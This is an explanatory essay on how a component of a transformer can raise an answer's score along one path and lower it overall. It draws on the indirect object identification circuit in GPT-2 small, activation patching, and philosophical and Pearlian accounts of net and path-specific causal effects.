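# How a part of a neural network can help along one path and hurt overall

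## How a component reaches the output, and how its influence is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts of a trained neural network compute its outputs. Much of the work involves determining whether a part helps to produce an answer or works against it. In the networks behind present-day language models, a single part affects the output along many routes at once. It may raise an answer's score along one route but lower it by more along others, so that its overall effect is to lower the score. Detecting this requires knowing how these networks are built and how researchers intervene on them.

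### The residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for every token that could come next. Most language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and then process these vectors in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each token, a head computes how much weight to put on that token and each earlier one, then gathers information from them in proportion to those weights. The MLP is a small network that processes each position separately.

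An attention head takes three inputs, of which the queries and keys determine which positions it attends to, and the values determine what information it moves from those positions. An earlier component can therefore influence a head in two ways, by changing where it attends or by changing the information it moves.

Each head and MLP adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier components have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. A component "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, and "writes" to it by addition. The heads within a layer work in parallel, and each adds a separate term.

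At the end, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a last matrix, the unembedding, to get the scores:

logits = W_U · (x₀ + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs) / s

Here x₀ is the original vector at the last token, W_U is the unembedding matrix and s is the rescaling factor. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write the output of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in nearly this form. They conclude that if s stays fixed, every component has a direct, linear connection to the scores, however early it sits. But s depends on the whole stream. They found that patching one component changed s little, but warn that deleting large contributors in the last few layers might change it a lot.

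So each head has an edge straight to the output. The same sum also feeds every later component, which creates the other paths. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads each. The layers are numbered from 0, so layer 10 is the second to last. A path to the output from a layer 10 head acting at the final token of a prompt can use or skip that layer's MLP, pass through one or none of the 12 heads in layer 11, and use or skip the last MLP. That makes 2 × 13 × 2 = 52 paths, one of which is direct. Counted the same way, a head in layer 0 has about seven quadrillion paths.

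Most of these paths probably have almost no effect, but the architecture allows the ones that matter to have opposite signs. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons act as erasers, which read what an earlier component has written and add its negative. If a head raises an answer's score and an eraser reads that head's output, the head's direct path to the output is positive and its path through the eraser is negative.

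### A sentence with two names

Much of the evidence on such cases comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause. A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and things.

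A token's logit is the raw score the model gives it. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to add up to one. The usual metric for this task is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, here logit(Mary) − logit(John). It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts in GPT-2 small, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. The right name had the higher logit of the two in 99.3% of prompts, but its mean probability was only 49% because the rest went to other tokens.

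Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give two reasons to measure the difference between the logits of "Mary" and the other name instead of the probability of "Mary". First, some components make any name more likely at this point in the sentence. They raise both logits, so taking the difference cancels their effect. Second, components add to the stream, and logits are close to linear in the stream, so a component that adds one unit in Mary's favour adds about one unit whatever the rest of the model has done. In contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where the probability started.

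The logit difference can rise because Mary's logit rose or because John's fell, so a component that increases the difference does not necessarily promote Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

### Patching and ablation

An activation is the set of numbers that a component produces for a given input. Inspecting it may reveal what information is present, but not whether the model uses that information. To find out, researchers change the activation and check whether the model's output changes.

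Patching does this with two prompts. One is the clean input, the prompt under study. The other is the reference input, which resembles it but differs in some chosen respect, for instance "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The procedure for a single head is short:

1. Run the model on the reference input and save the head's output.
2. Run the model on the clean input, but overwrite the head's output with the saved one and let everything after it recompute.
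3. Compare the logit difference (still Mary against John) with that of the untouched clean run.

The effect is the clean value minus the value with the reference activation in place. Suppose the clean logit difference is 3.5. If patching lowers it to 2.5, the head's effect is +1, and the head was helping. If patching raises it to 4.5, the effect is −1. One can also insert a clean activation into a run on the reference input. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not symmetric and can give very different results.

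A patch measures the effect of the differences between the original input and the reference input, so the choice of reference determines what it can detect. No name occurs twice in the sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie, so patching from it changes both which names appear and whether one is repeated. A narrower reference keeps Mary and John but makes Mary the giver: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Both prompts now repeat a name, so a head that detects only that some name is repeated, not which one, will show no effect.

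Ablation is the broader practice of replacing an activation in order to remove what it carried. It comes in several forms, which differ in the replacement:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. A head that was copying "Mary" into the stream now adds nothing.
- Mean ablation uses an average over many prompts. The same head now adds a blur of many names, which still carries the information that some name belongs here.
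- Resample ablation uses the activation from one other prompt. The head now adds "Alice", say. This is the same operation as patching from a reference input.

Wang and colleagues rejected zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant, and zero ablation gave noisy results in practice. They instead replaced outputs with their means over sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging over the IOI prompts would have removed too little, because every prompt repeats a name and the average would have preserved that information.

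The choice of ablation method affects how much of a signal an experiment removes. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places these methods on one scale, where +1 is the component's clean activation, −1 is its activation on a partner prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 is the midpoint. The positions of zero and mean ablation on this scale vary from prompt to prompt, and the position of a resampled activation should depend on the donor prompt. Two studies may therefore both report that they "removed" a head when one weakened its signal and the other reversed it.

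### The heads behind the answer

With these tools Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output of GPT-2 small, looking first for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. They arrived at a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. In the example sentence, the groups do the following:

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At "went", record that the token before it was "John" |
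| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | Give the same signal by another way: from the second "John" they attend to "went", using the record left there |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", pick up this signal and steer the name movers' attention away from John, the subject (S) |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At "to", attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
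| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are knocked out |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but write against the name they attend to |

One of their experiments shows how much patching can change a model's output. They took the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads from prompts in which the two names had swapped roles, and inserted them into runs on the original prompts. The average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favoured John about as strongly as it had favoured Mary, even though the other 140 heads still received the original sentence.

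Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit has gaps. When they mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, 87% of the logit difference remained, which is a good result. But when they searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, they found gaps between the two effects as large as 3.09 in logit difference. They also left the MLPs out of their analysis. GPT-2 small can still do the task when any one MLP other than the first is removed, but not when all the MLPs after the first are removed together.

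Even so, IOI remains a standard test case four years on. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for finding circuits, describes IOI as the most-replicated task in the circuit-finding literature and checks six search algorithms against the known list of heads. *IBCircuit* (2026) uses the task to test a new search method. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) regard the circuit as the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model, because people characterised each group of heads by hand.

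The table above describes only GPT-2 small, and another model with the same accuracy may divide the work differently. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that shared one training recipe and differed from each other only in random seed. All six solved the task at least 98.9% of the time. They then looked for the smallest set of heads in each model for which replacing the heads' activations with those from another prompt reliably produces that prompt's answer. GPT-2 small needed three heads, and each of the other models needed two.

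The last row of the table is the difficult case. Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time, with three-name sentences as the reference. Patching head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7), one of the two negative name movers, raised the logit difference by 1.25, and patching the other, head 11.10, raised it by 0.83. Their effects are therefore −1.25 and −0.83, and the model does better on this task when either head is patched. Heimersheim and Nanda consider such heads an unsolved problem for circuit analysis, because a proposed circuit that leaves them out can match or beat the full model while missing many of the parts that help.

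A head whose total effect on the right answer is negative may still promote that answer along some paths. Head 10.7 has 52 paths to the output from the last token, and a single patch changes what travels along all of them. Lieberum and colleagues point out that a component's indirect effects could in theory cancel its direct effect, or outweigh it and reverse the sign of the total effect. They saw something similar in Chinchilla, where the two components with the largest direct effects on the right answer had much smaller total effects, and they had no satisfying explanation for the gap. A head could in principle promote "Mary" along its direct edge but work against it more strongly through the components that read from the head, so that removing the head would improve the answer.

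## Net effect and effect along a path: can a cause both promote and prevent?

If a head promotes "Mary" along one path and works against it along another, which does it really do? Philosophers of causation have argued over such questions since the 1970s, and their standard example is the contraceptive pill.

### The pill and the blood clot

The birth control pill affects a woman's risk of thrombosis, the formation of a clot inside a blood vessel, in two ways. It produces a chemical in her blood that makes clots more likely, but it also lowers her risk by preventing pregnancy, which can itself cause clots. Hesslow published the case in 1976 as a counterexample to probabilistic theories of causation, on which a cause raises the probability of its effect.

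The medical facts roughly fit the story. *Oral Contraceptives, Hormone Replacement Therapy and Thrombosis*, a medical review published online in 2017, describes the pill as the major cause of thrombotic disease in young women, although the absolute risk is small (up to 1 in 1,000 in the first year of use). According to Patient.info's *Does the contraceptive pill increase your risk of blood clots*, pregnancy carries a far higher risk than the combined pill. So a woman who would probably become pregnant without the pill may be less likely to get a clot if she takes it. In *Of Humean Bondage*, Christopher Hitchcock (2003) restricts the case to women who are fertile, sexually active, under 35, non-smokers and otherwise at low risk. He says the pill lowers their overall probability of thrombosis.

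If causes raise the probability of their effects, the pill prevents thrombosis in these women. Yet the chemical still forms in their blood and promotes clots, which is why people call thrombosis a side effect of the pill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) adjusts the numbers so that the two influences cancel exactly. The pill then makes no difference to the probability of thrombosis, even though it acts on it in two ways.

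### Eells: one population, one answer

Ellery Eells refused to say that the pill does both. He was concerned with type-level claims, which relate kinds of events (taking the pill, getting a clot), as opposed to token-level claims about one woman's clot. As Naftali Weinberger, in *Path-Specific Effects* (2019), presents his position, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. X is a positive causal factor for Y in a population if X raises the probability of Y in every background context in that population. It is a negative factor if it lowers the probability in every context. A background context fixes all the other causes of Y, except those that X itself affects.
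2. The exception covers mediators, the variables through which X acts, and we must leave these free. Suppose you phone a friend who has no caller ID. Your call makes the phone ring, and she picks up. If we hold the ringing fixed, your call makes no difference to whether she picks up, and we would have to conclude that phoning people does not get them to answer.
3. Pregnancy and the blood chemical are both mediators. So we leave them free and compare women who take the pill with women who do not, within one context.
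4. That comparison has a single result. The probability of thrombosis goes up, goes down or stays where it is.
5. Hence there is no population in which the pill is causally relevant to thrombosis in two ways.

Eells conceded that the pill affects both pregnancy and the blood chemical, and that each of these affects thrombosis. He also agreed that the strength of these relationships can vary between populations, so the net effect can vary too.

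He even had a category, "mixed" causes, for factors that raise the probability of the effect in some contexts and lower it in others. Hitchcock gives John Dupré's example of a hypothetical rare gene whose carriers are slightly more likely to get lung cancer if they do not smoke. If such a gene existed, Eells would call smoking a mixed cause of lung cancer in the human population. But this category does not help with the pill, because the pill's two influences act on the same woman, whereas smoking would harm most people and protect a few others.

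The phone example supports less than Eells needed. It shows that holding a mediator fixed gives the wrong answer about whether calling matters at all. But if calling makes no difference once the ringing is fixed, we still learn that calls work only through the ringing. If your friend had caller ID, she might answer your calls and ignore other people's. Holding the ringing fixed would then reveal a second path, from who is calling to whether she picks up.

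### Cartwright: sometimes hold the mediator fixed

Nancy Cartwright thought Eells's rule missed something real. In Weinberger's reconstruction, she replied that some women have the blood chemical for a reason other than the pill, and if one of them gets a clot because of the chemical, the pill did not cause it. To study the path through the chemical, we therefore have to pick out the women whose chemical came from the pill and whose clot came from the chemical.

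Now suppose that these processes are partly random. Two women could be alike in every property and still differ in whether the pill produced the chemical in them, so no list of background factors would distinguish them. Cartwright concluded that we have to appeal to token causation, meaning what caused what in each particular woman.

This led her to a different rule about mediators, which was to hold pregnancy fixed except in women in whom the pill had prevented it. She wanted to apply this rule even when measuring the net effect. The pill affects the mediators differently in different women, and she thought averaging across women would obscure its "true causal role".

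Eells answered with another phone example. In 90% of cases, your call makes the phone ring and your friend picks up. In the other 10%, a device makes the phone ring at random, whether or not you have called. In one series of calls, the device happens to go off every time. Your calls caused none of the ringing, so under Cartwright's rule we hold the ringing fixed, and calling is then irrelevant to picking up. Eells held that calling raises the probability of picking up by 0.9, because a type-level claim concerns a representative sample, and this series is not one.

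Weinberger agrees that the example defeats Cartwright's rule. He also doubts her argument's premise that the women differ from one another in some way that matters to the pill's effect. If some are more prone to become pregnant than others, for instance because they are more sexually active, Eells's background contexts already hold such factors fixed. If they are equally prone and only chance determines who becomes pregnant, they differ in what happened to them, which need not mean that the pill had a different effect on them.

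### Weinberger: both influences in the same woman

Weinberger argues that Eells and Cartwright both tied the question to differences between women. Cartwright treated the net effect as an average over women in whom the pill works differently. Eells denied that it was such an average, and so rejected the idea of separate effects along paths. Neither had a way to describe two opposed influences in a single woman.

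Some made-up numbers show why the difference matters. Suppose that in one population the pill affects every woman in the same way. It raises her risk of a clot by 2 in 10,000 through the blood chemical and lowers it by 3 in 10,000 by preventing pregnancy, so each woman's risk falls by 1 in 10,000, and so does the average. In another population, the pill raises the risk by 2 in 10,000 for 40% of the women and lowers it by 3 in 10,000 for the other 60%. The average again falls by 1 in 10,000, but a doctor could do better by prescribing the pill only to the 60% who benefit. In the first population every woman benefits equally, so the only way to lower the average risk further is to change the pill.

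The same confusion can arise with a neural network. A head whose average effect over many prompts is −1 might help on 40% of them and hurt on the rest, or it might help along one path and hurt along another on every prompt. Sorting the prompts into groups would reveal the first case but not the second.

Weinberger replaces the comparison between women with questions about how one woman's risk of thrombosis would change. If she takes the pill but her chance of pregnancy stays what it would have been without it, the change in her risk is the pill's effect along the paths that bypass pregnancy. If she does not take the pill but her chance of pregnancy falls as if she had, the change in her risk is the pill's effect through pregnancy.

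If the influences simply add up, two equations describe the case:

M = aX + U_M

Y = bM + cX + U_Y

Here X is taking the pill, M is pregnancy and Y is thrombosis. U_M and U_Y stand for everything else that affects M and Y. Increasing X by one unit changes Y by c along the direct path and by ab through pregnancy, so the total effect is ab + c. Because a is negative and b and c are positive, the pill lowers the risk overall whenever ab is larger in size than c.

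The blood chemical is not in these equations. Its influence is part of c, because "direct" only means that the path passes through no other variable in the model. If we added the chemical to the model, the path through it would become indirect. Weinberger sees this as an advantage, because one can measure the effect through pregnancy without knowing how the pill acts along its other paths. He takes his general definitions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who also covered cases in which the influences do not simply add up.

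Eells had anticipated part of this. He granted that the pill would have a different total effect in a population where it did not affect pregnancy, but he denied that we could learn anything from such a population about women in whom it does. Weinberger replies that the woman in his thought experiment still behaves as if the same equations governed her. We set her chance of pregnancy to the value those equations give for a woman who is not on the pill. The only other change is that her taking the pill no longer has any influence along the path through pregnancy.

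This reply assumes modularity, which means that one can disrupt a single causal relationship in a system without changing the others. Cartwright has criticised the assumption, and Daniel Hausman and James Woodward have defended it. It is easy to violate by accident. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a neuron stimulates one neuron and inhibits another. Severing all of its outgoing connections disrupts both relationships at once, so the result does not show what either connection does alone. Removing a whole attention head has the same problem.

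### Net and component effects

Hitchcock had already distinguished the two kinds of effect in *A Tale of Two Effects* (2001). In *Of Humean Bondage* he compares them to forces in Newtonian mechanics, where the component forces on a body add up to a net force. The pill has two component effects on thrombosis, one positive and one negative, and its net effect is negative. The question "Does the pill cause thrombosis?" has no single answer because it could be about either component effect or the net effect.

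Hitchcock does not think philosophers should go on to decide whether the net effect or the effect along a path is real causation. Once we know how the pill acts along each path and overall, deciding whether it "really" causes thrombosis would not help us explain a clot, choose a treatment or assign blame.

Whether the net effect or a component effect matters depends on the decision, as two of Hitchcock's examples show. Carla is fertile and sexually active, and refuses to take the pill because it causes thrombosis. This is a mistake, because the net effect matters for her decision, and she is more likely to get a clot without the pill. Now suppose someone asks a drug company to make a safer pill, and the company refuses on the grounds that its pill already prevents thrombosis. This is a bad excuse, because the harmful component effect works by a path that bypasses pregnancy, so it might be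 possible to remove it and keep the contraceptive benefit. Hitchcock adds that manufacturers have largely done this since Hesslow's paper. That seems too optimistic, because according to the medical review, current low-dose pills still carry the risk.

He also considers a single user of the pill, Betty, who develops thrombosis. Did she get it because of the pill or despite it? The same puzzle arises with only one woman, which supports Weinberger's view that it doesn't come from differences between women.

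Weinberger objects that Hitchcock leaves net and component effects unconnected. Hitchcock aimed to show that they are distinct concepts and did not try to explain how component effects contribute to net effects. Weinberger notes that in some models, one finds a component effect by holding the mediator at a chosen value while changing the cause. But Hitchcock gives no guidance on which value to choose, and in many systems the choice changes the result. Weinberger bases the choice on the total effect being studied. For the change from no pill to pill, the mediator keeps the value it would have without the pill. The path's effect is then the part of that change that would get through if no other path transmitted it.

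Two researchers who both report a "component effect" may disagree without either having made a mistake, if they held the mediator at different values.

### Total and contributing causes

Woodward draws a similar distinction in terms of experiments. His basic notion is an intervention, which sets a variable to a value and can affect the outcome only through that variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses it to define several kinds of cause. X is a total cause (or net cause) of Y if some intervention on X changes Y. X is a direct cause of Y if changing X changes Y while separate interventions hold all other variables fixed, including those on the paths from X to Y. The notion of a contributing cause extends direct causation to longer routes, so it includes cases where X affects Y through another variable Z.

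If two paths cancel exactly, no intervention on X alone will change Y, so X is not a total cause of Y. But if we fix Z and then change X, Y does change, so X is a direct cause of Y. These claims are consistent because they describe different experiments.

We can use Woodward's terms to say that a component contributes along a certain path, but not whether this contribution outweighs the others. We need the amounts in Weinberger's equations to compare them. Philosophers still regard total, contributing, direct and indirect causes as separate and useful concepts. Kistler's *Metaphysics of Causation* (2025) lists all four among the concepts that current theories can distinguish, although none of those theories reduces causation to something else.

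### A component with two paths

The same arithmetic applies to a network. Take a component C that goes from 0 on the reference input to 1 on the clean input. It reaches the metric by two paths. Its direct edge to the output adds 2. It also raises another component, D, by 1.5, and each unit of D subtracts 2 from the metric. Suppose that the metric is 4 when C is at 0. Then:

D = 1.5 × C

metric = 4 + 2 × C − 2 × D

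When C is 1, D is 1.5 and the metric is 4 + 2 − 3 = 3. The direct effect of C is +2, its effect through D is 1.5 × (−2) = −3, and its net effect is −1.

We can use these numbers to predict the results of three experiments. Removing C means setting it back to 0 everywhere. Cutting a path means setting C back to 0 for that path only, while the other path still receives 1.

| Experiment | Direct edge adds | Path through D adds | Metric | Change |
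|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything intact | +2 | −3 | 3 | none |
| Remove C | 0 | 0 | 4 | +1 |
| Cut only the direct edge | 0 | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| Cut only the path through D | +2 | 0 | 6 | +3 |

Removing C improves the metric, so C hurts overall, but cutting its direct edge makes the metric worse, so C helps along that edge. As with any patch, the change in the metric has the opposite sign to the effect being measured.

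"C promotes the answer along its direct edge" and "C suppresses the answer overall" are both true. The first describes what happens when we cut that edge, and the second what happens when we remove C. Someone deciding whether to delete C is in Carla's position and needs the net effect. Someone who hopes to improve the network by altering its connections is in the drug company's position, and the effects along the paths matter more to them, because cutting the path through D gains three times as much as deleting C.

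Cutting the path from C through D is a different experiment from deleting D. In the example, D receives input only from C, so the two have the same effect. But suppose other components add 1 to D. Then D is 2.5 on the clean input and subtracts 5 from the metric. Deleting D would raise the metric by 5, of which only 3 is due to C.

Weinberger's disagreement with Hitchcock makes no difference in this example, because the effects along the two paths add up. Moving C from 0 to 1 along the direct edge adds 2 whether we hold D at 0, 1.5 or 10. If the strength of the direct edge depended on D, we would have to specify the value at which we held D.

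If C raised D by 1 instead of 1.5, the path through D would contribute −2 and the two paths would cancel exactly. Removing C would then leave the metric unchanged, although cutting either path alone would move it by 2. A researcher who only removed C might wrongly conclude that it plays no part in the task.

### Is a path effect only bookkeeping?

A sceptic might accept this arithmetic but deny that it describes anything real. On this view, all that happens in the network is that C lowers the metric by 1, and we choose to split that −1 into +2 and −3, much as an accountant might choose how to divide a loss between two departments.

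If this were right, any two numbers that add up to −1 would do equally well, such as +7 for the direct edge and −8 for the path through D. But then cutting the direct edge should lower the metric by 7, and it lowers it by 2. An accountant can divide the loss differently without making a false prediction about what would happen if one department closed, but anyone who misstates the effect along a path wrongly predicts what would happen if that path were cut.

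We also could not recover the path effects from the net effect. For example, removing C raises the metric by 1, and so does removing a component that has only a direct edge with an effect of −1. A researcher who only removes components therefore cannot tell the two apart. Cutting their direct edges distinguishes them, because the metric falls by 2 for C and rises by 1 for the other component.

Experimenters outside machine learning use the same kind of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a geneticist who suspects that one group of genes produces a trait, and that a second group takes over if the first is inactive. Switching off the first group may then leave the trait unchanged. So the geneticist keeps the second group inactive while varying the first, and checks whether the trait changes.

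Everyday judgements about causes also depend on paths. *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock, 2001) describes a trainee assassin who shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee does not. The victim would have died either way, yet we have no doubt that the trainee killed him. Hitchcock's explanation is that we hold fixed the fact that the supervisor did not shoot. If the trainee had not shot either, the victim would have lived.

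Some disputes are about the effect along one path. Weinberger takes an example from Pearl about discrimination in hiring. Being black in the United States may leave a person with fewer opportunities to gain qualifications, and she may not get a job as a result. That alone would not show that the employer discriminated. To find that out, we ask whether she would have been more likely to get the job if she had not been black but had the same qualifications. This question is about the direct effect of race on the decision. We can't answer it from the total effect, which also includes the effect of race through qualifications.

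The sceptic is right that a claimed path effect cannot be tested unless someone can cut the path without disturbing the rest of the system. This is a serious difficulty with the pill, because nobody can give a woman the pill, keep her chance of pregnancy as it was, and then compare the result with what happens when the same woman takes the pill normally. With a neural network, a researcher can make this kind of comparison by running the same prompt repeatedly and changing what a single edge carries each time.

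## Defining a path-specific effect, and when it can be identified

The arithmetic for components C and D was easy because their effects add up. In a real network, effects often don't add up, for instance because a softmax turns each head's attention scores into weights. The effect along one path can then depend on the values passed along the other paths, so a definition has to specify those values.

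### From controlled to natural effects

One way to isolate a direct effect is to hold every mediator at some chosen value while varying the cause. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, calls the result a controlled direct effect. Let x be the new value of the cause, x* its reference value, and Y(x, m) the outcome when the cause is x and the mediator is m. Then:

controlled direct effect at m = Y(x, m) − Y(x*, m)

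Each value of m gives one such effect, and in nonlinear systems these effects can differ. In Pearl's example, a drug gives people headaches, and some of them take aspirin for the pain. One patient takes aspirin if and only if he is on the drug, and the drug works for him only in combination with aspirin. The drug therefore does nothing for him if we hold his aspirin at zero, but cures him if we hold it at a normal dose.

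Pearl's alternative is the rule that Weinberger later applied to the pill: the mediator keeps the value it has under x*. Write M(x*) for the amount of aspirin the patient would take without the drug:

natural direct effect = Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*)

This patient takes no aspirin when untreated, so the natural direct effect of the drug on him is zero.

The same idea gives a definition of indirect effects, which the older method could not provide. Holding variables fixed can block every path that runs through them, but it can't block the edge that goes straight from the cause to the outcome. To get the natural indirect effect, we withhold the drug and give the patient as much aspirin as he would have taken on it:

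natural indirect effect = Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*)

If aspirin alone does nothing for his disease, the indirect effect is zero too. Yet the drug cures him, because he takes aspirin with it. The drug's total effect on him is therefore not the sum of its direct and indirect effects, and the difference comes from the interaction between the drug and the aspirin.

Pearl shows why the natural version is useful with the example of a manufacturer who could stop a drug from causing headaches and wants to know whether the drug would still work. Some patients would stop taking aspirin, while others would continue because they take it for different reasons, so we can't model the change by assigning everyone the same aspirin dose. We also can't set everyone's headache to zero, since people get headaches that the drug did not cause. The manufacturer would be removing only the drug's influence on headaches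 and leaving the rest of the system alone.

Ablations of a network differ in the same way. If researchers set all later heads to zero and then vary an earlier one, they measure a controlled effect, because they chose the value zero. If they instead hold the later heads at their outputs from a reference run, they measure a natural effect.

### Choosing edges

Pearl extended the natural effects to any set of paths. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, restate his definition and work out when experiments can reveal the effect. They assume a graph in which a function f computes each node from its parents (the nodes with edges into it) and from u, which stands for everything outside the model. The definition then amounts to four steps:

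1. Choose a set of edges, g, along which the change may pass. These edges are open and all others are blocked.
2. Set the cause to x* and record the value of every node.
3. Set the cause to x and recompute the nodes in order. Each node receives the new values of its parents along open edges and their recorded values along blocked ones.
4. Subtract the outcome in step 2 from the outcome in step 3.

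As a formula, with pa(g) for a node's parents along open edges and pa* for the recorded values of its other parents:

f_g(pa(g), u) = f(pa(g), pa*, u)

effect along g = Y_g(x, u) − Y(x*, u)

Y_g is the outcome when every node uses its modified function f_g. The path-specific effect is the natural direct effect when only the edge from the cause to the outcome is open, and the natural indirect effect when only that edge is blocked. Applying the definition to C and D gives the same +2 and −3 as before.

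Pearl demonstrates it on a graph with four nodes. The cause X has edges to Z and W, Z has edges to W and Y, and W has an edge to the outcome Y. Suppose that the functions are:

Z = 2X

W = X + 3Z

Y = 5 + 2Z − W

When X is 0, Z and W are 0 and Y is 5. When X is 1, Z is 2, W is 7 and Y is 2, so the total effect is −3.

To find the effect along X → Z → W → Y, we open those three edges and block X → W and Z → Y. Z becomes 2. W receives this 2 from Z but still receives 0 from X, so it becomes 6. Y receives the 6 from W but still receives 0 from Z, so it falls to −1. The effect is −1 − 5 = −6. The other two paths work the same way:

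| Open path | Z | W | Y | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → W → Y | 0 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| X → Z → Y | 2 | 0 | 9 | +4 |
| X → Z → W → Y | 2 | 6 | −1 | −6 |

The three effects sum to −3 because these functions are linear. For the path in the last row, Z has to pass 2 to W and 0 to Y in the same run.

### The recanting witness

That requirement is a problem outside a computer. Avin and colleagues consider an investigator who knows the graph but not the functions, and who can run every possible experiment on a population, setting any variables to any values and recording the distribution of the others. An effect is identifiable from experiments if these results always determine it, meaning that any two models with the same graph and the same results in every experiment must also have the same effect.

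They prove that a path-specific effect is not identifiable if the graph contains a node, other than the cause, with all three of the following:

- an open path from the cause to the node
- an open path from the node to the outcome
- a blocked path from the node to the outcome

They call such a node a recanting witness, because it has to behave along one path as if the cause had changed and along another as if it had not. The effect is identifiable if there is no such node and no hidden factor influences more than one variable. In the four-node graph, Z is a recanting witness when only the longest path is open. Avin and colleagues note that linear models are an exception to their result, so an investigator who knew that the functions were linear could still find the −6 by multiplying the coefficients along the path.

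Their example is AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS. In their simplified model, it causes pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and severe headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, but headaches affect it only through painkillers.

Suppose we suspect that antibiotics and AZT are harmful in combination. We might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. This means blocking the edge from antibiotics to survival. Pneumonia is then a recanting witness, because it must take its value with AZT along its direct edge to survival and its value without AZT along the path through antibiotics.

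To calculate the effect, we would need to know how often the same patient would have pneumonia with AZT but not without it. A trial can't tell us. Avin and colleagues prove this by constructing two models that agree on every experiment and disagree on such a joint probability. Relabelled to fit the AZT case, the models describe two populations:

| Patients | Population 1: pneumonia without AZT / with AZT | Population 2: pneumonia without AZT / with AZT |
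|---|---|---|
| First third | yes / no | yes / yes |
| Second third | no / yes | no / yes |
| Last third | no / yes | no / no |

In both populations, a trial would find pneumonia in one third of the patients without AZT and in two thirds of those with it. Suppose doctors give antibiotics to everyone with pneumonia and nobody else. If patients take AZT but get only the antibiotics they would have had without AZT, two thirds of population 1 would have untreated pneumonia, compared with one third of population 2. More people would presumably die in population 1, but we couldn't tell from any trial which population we had.

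We can answer the corresponding question about painkillers. Headaches influence survival only through painkillers, so blocking the edge from painkillers to survival has the same effect as blocking the edge from AZT to headaches. We can then give headaches the same value on every path, the one they would have without AZT, and estimate the effect from two ordinary experiments.

Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, explain that observing such a mixed case directly would require two experiments on the same subject. We would give the subject one treatment and record the mediator, then give the other treatment while setting the mediator to the recorded value. This is rarely possible with people. They also show that the lack of a recanting witness is not enough to identify natural effects, because identification rests on a further assumption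 that no experiment on the same variables can check.

One proposed solution is to split the cause into parts that act along different paths. Suppose a study of smoking has high blood pressure as the mediator and heart attack as the outcome. If nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the rest of the cigarette doesn't affect blood pressure, then a nicotine-free cigarette leaves blood pressure as it would be in a non-smoker but still affects the risk of heart attack directly. A trial with such cigarettes would measure the path-specific effect without requiring anyone to smoke and not smoke at the same time.

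Recanting witnesses still cause problems in medical research. In *Recanting twins*, Vo, Williams and colleagues (2024) studied whether prescriptions of gabapentin or pregabalin lead to opioid use disorder through anxiety and depression. Benzodiazepine use is a possible recanting witness, because the prescriptions may affect it and it could influence both patients' mental health and their opioid use. Vo and colleagues replace the witness's value on some paths with a random draw from its distribution. The resulting effects can be estimated, but when a recanting witness is present, they are no longer the path-specific effects that Pearl defined.

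### Running the same subject twice

By this criterion, path-specific effects in a transformer seem unidentifiable. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that the residual stream creates a recanting witness for every component. The state of the stream just before a head's layer affects the output both through the head and through the residual connection that skips it. If we open the path through the head and block the path around it, that state has to take two values at once. Component C is also a recanting witness if the input is the cause and we open only C's direct edge to the output, because C feeds both the output and D.

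However, the theorem is about investigators who don't know the functions and can't rerun a subject. Someone with a copy of a network's weights knows every function and can rerun the network on the same input. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a network as a causal model with no internal randomness, so a given input and intervention always produce the same activations and output.

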